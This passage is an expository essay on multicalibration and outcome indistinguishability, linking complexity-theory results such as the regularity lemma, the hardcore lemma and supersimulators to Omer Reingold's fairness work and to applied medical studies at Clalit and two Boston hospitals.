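Part of the support for the clique assumption came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of three-variable conditions, needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0. It implied that no algorithm can find a clique of k points in a graph of n points in time f(k)·n^o(k), where f is any computable function and the exponent o(k) grows more slowly than k. Counting cliques is at least as hard as finding one, so counting them within that time also seemed impossible.

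OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^O(n log log n/√log n) time and can also count the solutions. But he stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis need not be false. A fast enough clique algorithm would have given a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but the new 3-SAT algorithm does not by itself give a fast enough clique algorithm. The refutation therefore removes this support for the assumption about cliques without disproving it.

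*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026), from the same month, contains a result closer to cliques. It refuted the Zero-Weight k-Clique hypotheses, which concern finding a clique whose link weights add up to zero. Under these hypotheses, no algorithm can lower the exponent k at all. The lower bound for predictors relies on a much weaker assumption, which still holds if a faster algorithm leaves the exponent proportional to k. The new algorithms do, however, weaken the case for two alternatives to clique counting that Dwork and colleagues had suggested for their proof, algebraic versions of k-SUM and k-orthogonal-vectors. Williams's algorithm for 3SUM, the case of k-SUM in which three numbers must add up to zero, runs in time O(n^1.9992), slightly below the n² that researchers had thought necessary. The usual evidence that orthogonal vectors is hard came from a stronger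 form of the hypothesis that OpenAI refuted.

A separate lower bound by Dwork and colleagues assumes only that BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP contains the problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory in any amount of time. If the two were equal, there would be fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, including the travelling salesman problem, for which Computational Complexity reports that the new 3-SAT method gives nothing new. The October results therefore do not undermine this bound. But it proves less than the clique version, which works with a fixed advantage ε and a population that is easy to generate. Here, generating the population may take exponential time, and ε has to shrink as the records get longer.

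### Fooling tests larger than the predictor

Another argument against small predictors does not depend on black boxes. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan showed that for any size s′ there is a Nature that no program of size s′ can approximate well, although a somewhat larger program computes it exactly. A test that runs the larger program and compares its answer with the outcome will distinguish every predictor of size s′ from Nature.

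Dwork and Tankala (2025) get around this limit in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*. The argument for that limit fixes the predictor's size and then picks a Nature to defeat it. They instead fix Nature first and let the predictor's size depend on it. For ε = 0.1 and any deterministic Nature on n-bit records, they show that there is a size s, at most polynomial in n, such that some predictor of size at most s fools every test of size up to s^100. They call such a predictor a *supersimulator*.

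The proof uses the update algorithm but allows tests as large as the hundredth power of the current predictor's size, so each correction makes the predictor much larger. As before, the squared error can fall only a limited number of times, so the process stops, at a point that depends on Nature. This result was already implicit in the 2020 code-access construction, because a test that reads a predictor's whole code must be larger than the predictor.

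Supersimulators restore one feature of generators, but they don't make predictors smaller. In the example, s could be as large as n^(10^300), and without knowing Nature nobody can say in advance which size will work. The guarantee also holds for a fixed advantage such as 0.1. Cryptographers require the advantage to be smaller than one over any polynomial, and at that level the bound on s is no longer polynomial.

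*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, cites a 2024 result that applies similar reasoning to neural networks. A network with the lowest possible squared error for its size is automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. The number is limited because accuracy can improve by a large amount only so many times as the size increases.

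### Results that went back to complexity theory

In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan in effect proved that multiaccurate predictors exist, before anyone had defined them. Their *regularity lemma* states that for every function, however complex, there is a simple function that tests of a given size cannot distinguish from it. Fairness researchers later strengthened multiaccuracy to multicalibration, and complexity theorists could then ask what the stronger property would add to their older theorems.

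Under Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma, any large, dense network can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look randomly scattered. Dwork, Lin and colleagues show that this kind of regularity corresponds to a strict form of multicalibration, and that multiaccuracy corresponds to a weaker lemma by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan. Ordinary multicalibration falls between the strict form and multiaccuracy, and it led them to a new, intermediate kind of regularity.

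Russell Impagliazzo's *hardcore lemma* of 1995 concerns yes-or-no functions that every small program often gets wrong. For any such function, there is a sizeable set of inputs on which no small program can do much better than guess. The regularity lemma gives a proof, but the set it finds is smaller than it could be. Multicalibration gives a set of the best possible size, and in 2025 researchers obtained the same size from calibration and multiaccuracy alone. Dwork, Lin and colleagues extended the hardcore lemma to functions with values between 0 and 1.

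The same efficiency helps determine how well a small program can tell two sources apart, given k independent samples from one of them. An earlier answer based on multicalibration compared programs of size s with programs larger by a factor of about k/ε⁶. Dwork and Tankala reduce that factor to k/ε², which is 10,000 times smaller for ε = 0.1. Supersimulators remove the size gap if the program size may depend on the two sources.

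Dwork and Tankala also use supersimulators to study *property testing*, in which a program is given the values of an unknown function on a few random inputs and must decide whether the function has some property. Eric Blais and Yuichi Yoshida had characterised the properties that a program with unlimited computing power can test from a fixed number of samples. Dwork and Tankala show that the properties small programs can test in this way are essentially those that depend only on the function's averages over a few parts of its domain, where a small program can also recognise which part an input belongs to. Their proof needs a simulator of the tester that fools functions slightly larger than itself, which the 2009 lemma could not provide.

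Multicalibration is not always the best tool, because if outcomes can take L values instead of two, the size of a multicalibrated predictor has to grow exponentially with L. The older lemmas give weaker guarantees but need only polynomial growth. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) contains an intermediate lemma that strengthens the older guarantees while keeping the growth polynomial. The paper applies it to *pseudoentropy*, the amount of randomness that a source appears to have to observers with limited computing power.

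## How Reingold explains the idea in public, and what applied studies show

In IRIF's *Interview with Omer Reingold, professor of computer science* (2024), Reingold explained his approach to fairness without mentioning indistinguishability. IRIF, a computer science institute in Paris, published the interview for a lecture of his. He started with stereotyping. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a lender's applicants. If the lender trains a predictor to minimise the average error over all applicants, the predictor may be accurate for the other 90% but poor for the minority, and the lender may then refuse loans to its well-off members. Reingold compared this with human prejudice that comes from convenience or limited exposure.

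His remedy was to make predictions accurate for many groups at once, including intersections of race, gender and age. For university admissions, he wanted predictions of students' success to be accurate both for applicants who took advanced courses at school and for those who didn't. When the interviewer asked about applicants who could become great but show no sign of it, Reingold replied that this problem isn't specific to fairness. He suggested also using predictions to decide which students need support, and having people review the results. Applicants who show no sign of their potential are in the same position as the strong borrower with a prediction of 0.6, whom no available test can distinguish from a weak one.

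Reingold changes the emphasis for theorists. In the abstract of *Learn Now, Optimize Later*, a talk at a workshop on the computational limits of learning, he describes a predictor that observers with limited computing power cannot refute with the data they have (Reingold, 2024). In his undated slides *Algorithmic Fairness & Loss Minimization*, he notes that statisticians and machine-learning researchers relate more easily to multicalibration, while complexity theorists and cryptographers relate more easily to outcome indistinguishability. At a workshop on sex and gender bias in data, Rothblum and Reingold (2022) gave a talk called *A Multi-Group Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*. Reingold also teaches a course on the subject, CS 256, which his Stanford profile lists for three academic years between 2022 and 2026.

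Reingold told IRIF that protecting an exponential number of groups does not take substantially more data or time than protecting a few. This is roughly right for data but not for time in general. In the slides he adds the condition that weak agnostic learning is efficient for the chosen groups, which he leaves out of the version for the general public. Computer scientists doubt that this condition holds for many natural collections of groups.

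In 2021, in the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*, Reingold said that fairness research "feels to me a little bit like cryptography in the '80s". He explained that cryptographers had already done a lot of good work by then but still lacked many basic definitions, which they worked out during that decade. Fairness already had more than 20 definitions when he said this. He thought the field needed all of them, as cryptography needs many notions of secrecy, but that somebody had to work out how they are related.

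The comparison with cryptography is weaker where definitions of fairness conflict. A cryptographer who achieves a strong notion of secrecy usually gets the weaker ones with it, but the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved in 2016 that two common definitions of fairness cannot both hold in most cases. Reingold named such conflicts as one of the field's big challenges.

### Accuracy as a form of fairness

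Multicalibration avoids some of these conflicts because it requires only accuracy. In his slides, Reingold asks "Accuracy as Fairness?" and answers that fairness is sometimes rooted in accuracy. His example is ageism in medicine. Doctors underdiagnose certain diseases in elderly patients because they mistake the symptoms for signs of ageing, and a learning algorithm may make this worse by concentrating on younger patients. He also warns against overcorrecting, since some of these symptoms do come from age.

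Reingold has limited the claim from the start. In the abstract of a 2017 talk on his work with Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, he said the work addresses only biases that the analysis of the data introduces, by accident or on purpose, and not biases in the data itself.

The example of older patients involves both kinds of bias. Suppose 20% of older patients have a disease, but doctors recognise only half of the cases. The recorded rate is then 10%, and a predictor that gives every older patient a 10% risk can pass every test on those records. Fitting the records more closely would not help these patients. But if a clinic thoroughly examines a random sample of older patients, it will find the disease in about 20%. On that sample, a distinguisher that outputs 1 for every sick patient has an advantage of 0.1, and the predictor can be corrected.

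Reingold described a remedy of this kind to IRIF, in which researchers add unbiased data to a large biased dataset and use it to correct what the algorithm learns. He said that in some cases no method can make up for flawed data, and that recognising these cases creates an incentive to collect new data. Lending is a common example, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Katrina Ligett, a computer scientist in the research programme that Reingold directs, told the Simons Foundation that a bank might therefore benefit from making some seemingly risky loans just to find out.

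Stanford Engineering's podcast episode with Reingold, *How to design algorithms with fairness in mind* (2022), also covered flawed historical data. In the slides, he suggests that multicalibration can still be useful when the data are unfair, either as grounds for rejecting them or as a more refined basis for affirmative action. For instance, a university that knows which applicants from poor schools are likely to graduate can favour those applicants instead of raising every score from those schools by the same amount.

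### What accurate predictions leave undecided

Even the true probabilities do not determine who should get a loan. The commercial bank that lends only when the chance of repayment is above 0.8 might serve two communities in which strong borrowers repay with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.3. Strong borrowers make up 80% of the first community and 20% of the second. The bank knows every probability exactly, so no distinguisher can find an error in its predictions. It lends to all the strong borrowers and none of the weak ones, which means it turns away about 8% of the people who would have repaid in the first community and 57% in the second.

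Making these two error rates equal requires giving up calibration or changing the cut-off for one community. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) asks how algorithms can support equitable policy despite such conflicts between mathematical definitions. Green proposes moving from "formal" to "substantive" fairness. On a substantive view, it matters why the second community has so few strong borrowers and what the refusals do to it, neither of which we can learn by comparing predictions with outcomes.

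Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected. He says an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and concludes that critics should look at the organisations and politics around the algorithm.

Reingold accepts part of this. He told IRIF that more loans can help a community's economy grow and that refusals may discourage people from applying in future, while loans that people cannot repay damage their credit scores. A prediction of repayment includes none of these effects. He also organised the 2022 annual meeting of the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, whose published goals include the warning that partial models and solutions "carry the risk of legitimizing discrimination". A bank could do this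 by presenting a multicalibrated predictor as proof that its lending is fair.

Narayanan's objection is weaker when a prediction leads directly to help. If a health service phones the patients with the highest predicted risk, underestimating the risk of one group means fewer of its members get a call.

### The Clalit studies

Clalit Health Services, which insures more than half of Israel's population, makes such calls. Noam Barda, Noa Dagan and colleagues, including Rothblum, tested multicalibration there on two widely used risk scores, one for cardiovascular disease and one for fractures caused by osteoporosis. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, each test covered more than a million patients. The researchers adjusted the scores on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity,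 socioeconomic status and immigration history, and kept only those with at least 5,000 members. One group in Reingold's slides is white women in their fifties with low socioeconomic status and a history of immigration.

The scores had been right on average but wrong for many of these groups. For each group, the researchers divided the average predicted risk by the observed risk, which should give a ratio of 1. After the adjustment, the 20th and 80th percentiles of this ratio were 0.97 and 1.07 for the cardiovascular score and 0.95 and 1.03 for the fracture score. The variance between groups fell by 98.8% and 95.7%, respectively.

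The adjustment did not make the scores worse at ranking patients. Both scores had a very slightly higher *AUROC*, the usual measure of ranking, which is the probability that a random patient who has the outcome received a higher prediction than a random patient who doesn't. These are strong results for large groups within one health service, but the researchers did not test the adjusted scores on patients from elsewhere.

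The best-known application came in March 2020, when Clalit needed to know which of its members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19 but had no patient records to learn this from. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, first trained a model on older records to predict who would be hospitalised with a severe respiratory infection or sepsis. They then took the death rates by age and sex reported in China, corrected them for differences between the two populations, and adjusted the model's predictions to match. The algorithm moved each group's average prediction to its target, and repeated this because correcting the average for women also changes the average for people in their sixties. It stopped when every group was within a tolerance of 1%.

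Clalit began using the predictor around the middle of March, just before the first COVID-19 death in Israel. Barda and colleagues later tested it on 4,179 infected patients, of whom 143 died. The predictor gave 15% of the patients a risk of at least 5%, and this group included 88% of those who died. Criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, such as being 65 or older or having diabetes, marked 40% of the patients as high-risk, including 98% of those who died. The predictor therefore flagged about 1,000 fewer people but missed about 14 more of those who died. It is the better choice if the staff can phone only a few hundred people, but the broader criteria are better if flagging somebody takes almost no resources.

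In *Algorithmic Fairness, Loss Minimization and Outcome Indistinguishability*, Reingold (2022) cites this predictor first among the theory's consequences. But Clalit's method was closer to multiaccuracy than to multicalibration, because the algorithm matched only the average for each group. It also defined groups only by age and sex, although Barda and colleagues point out that it can handle hundreds of overlapping groups. They had planned to add groups with particular illnesses but dropped the plan because of doubts about the Chinese data.

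The adjustment clearly improved calibration, since the original predictions were much too low for COVID-19 deaths. However, the published calibration curve pools all patients, so it can't show whether the predictor was accurate for, say, poor immigrants in their seventies. The study is good evidence that published averages can make an existing model useful for a new disease, but it provides little evidence about fairness.

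Barda and colleagues say their most important limitation is that nobody could test the predictions before patient records existed, so a bad model could have gone into use at a critical time. Reingold's slides call the pace at which theory reached practice "exciting and scary". Clalit has since adopted internal rules for introducing AI tools. Ran Balicer of the Clalit Research Institute described these rules as heavily influenced by the work of Reingold's programme at the Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* (2024).

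### Small groups in emergency departments

Few hospitals have enough patients to require 5,000 people in every group, and predictions for small groups are hard to check. If 100 people receive a prediction of 0.3 and the prediction is exactly right, the share who have the outcome can easily be anywhere from 21% to 39% by chance. A hospital would need about 8,000 people to confirm the prediction to within one percentage point.

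Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues studied this problem at two Boston hospitals in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025). Their models predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, so that staff could start looking for a bed earlier. The data covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital. In each of 100 trials, the researchers trained the models on a random half of the visits and tested them on the other half. They compared uncorrected models with models multicalibrated for race, ethnicity and gender separately, and with models multicalibrated for their intersections.

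At Beth Israel, the average calibration error on intersecting groups was 0.083 without correction, 0.074 when the attributes were corrected separately, and 0.065 when their intersections were used. At the children's hospital, the errors were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value. Using intersections reduced the error further at both hospitals, but at the children's hospital about four-fifths of the total improvement came from correcting the attributes separately.

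The remaining errors were still much larger than 0.01, the tolerance the researchers had set for the algorithm. Small groups are a likely reason, since the algorithm ignored any slice with less than 0.1% of the visits. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made 427 visits to Beth Israel, or 0.27% of the total. Once these are divided by gender and predicted risk, at most two slices can be large enough for the algorithm to check. Lett and colleagues acknowledge that scarce data on people who belong to several marginalised groups can make intersectional fairness hard to achieve.

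The outcome predicted in this study also shows why accuracy is not always enough. Hospital staff decide whom to admit, and at Beth Israel 39% of white patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14% of Black patients' visits. Differences in age or illness might explain the gap, since admitted patients were on average 12 years older than discharged ones. The staff may also have admitted too few Black patients. A multicalibrated predictor reproduces the gap in either case.

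### When correction is worth the effort

Correcting a predictor after training takes extra data, and a good model may not need it. In 2024, Hansen, Devic and colleagues published the first comprehensive study of when this correction is needed, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, using a broad set of tabular, image and language datasets. A later genetics paper, *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions*, cites recent studies as suggesting that minimal adjustment is often enough. This fits the theoretical result that, at most sizes, a neural network with the lowest possible squared error for its size is already multicalibrated.

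Correction helped in the genetics paper, which studied programs that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. The programs appeared calibrated overall but were miscalibrated for particular kinds of variant. Recalibrating them for those kinds fixed this and also raised the AUROC of several programs.

At the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* (2026), Reingold's doctoral student Charlotte Peale presented a result that could help detect such cases. Every prediction implies an expected error. If a borrower has a 0.6 chance of repaying, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the lending example in which everyone receives 0.6, 0.24 is the correct average error across all borrowers, but the error is 0.18 for the strong half and 0.30 for the weak half. A second model, trained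 only to predict the first one's errors, could detect this difference. Peale's result is that a predictor's level of multicalibration is equivalent to how well its own error estimates compete with those of such outside models. A bank could therefore train a second model and correct the predictor only if the second model estimates the errors noticeably better.

Peale also pointed out that calibration doesn't separate uncertainty inherent in the world from uncertainty due to the model's limitations. A doctor who sees a risk of 50% cannot tell from calibration alone whether more data would improve the prediction.

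Language models are a newer subject for this research. Reingold told IRIF in 2024 that ChatGPT also makes predictions, about the next word, and that researchers still have to explore what fairness means for it. Several talks at the 2026 meeting were about language models, including one on the cultural values their answers favour.

### Using a predictor on a different population

A predictor trained at one hospital may be used at another, or at the same hospital years later. In his slides, Reingold asks whether Princeton Hospital can rely on a study of a health policy at Stanford Hospital. Suppose the policy works for 90% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, and 80% of Stanford's patients are younger but only 30% of Princeton's are. The success rate is then 82% at Stanford and 62% at Princeton. A predictor that gives everybody an 82% chance of success is perfectly calibrated at Stanford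 but 20 percentage points too high at Princeton. A predictor that is right on average for each age group gives the correct overall rate at both hospitals.

Statisticians usually solve this problem by estimating *propensity scores*, which measure how much more or less common each kind of patient is at the second hospital, and reweighting the first hospital's data accordingly. Let w(i) be that ratio for patient i. Princeton's true success rate is the Stanford average of w(i) × y, and the predicted rate is the Stanford average of w(i) × p(i). The error at Princeton is therefore

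E[w(i) × (y − p(i))]

with the average taken over Stanford's patients. If w is among the tests that the predictor passed at Stanford, this number is close to zero. Nobody needs to know in advance which hospital will use the predictor, provided that the class of tests is rich enough to contain the right w. Reingold and four co-authors proved this in 2022 and found in experiments that their method was competitive with propensity scores.

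Those experiments concerned averages for a whole population. The idea that the method also keeps medical predictions accurate for subgroups was only theoretical until Kapash, Barda and colleagues, including Reingold, examined it in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (2025). They trained models on real-world data, applied an adapted form of multiaccuracy to them, and studied its effect when patient data change from one place or time to another.

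The proof assumes that patients with the same record have the same chance of success at both hospitals. If Princeton's surgeons are better, or a new treatment arrives, p(i) can be wrong for everybody there even though it passed every test at Stanford. Clalit took a similar risk in 2020 when it applied Chinese death rates to Israeli patients. Barda and colleagues corrected these rates only for age and sex, and they warn that such a coarse correction can cause significant bias if the two populations differ enough.
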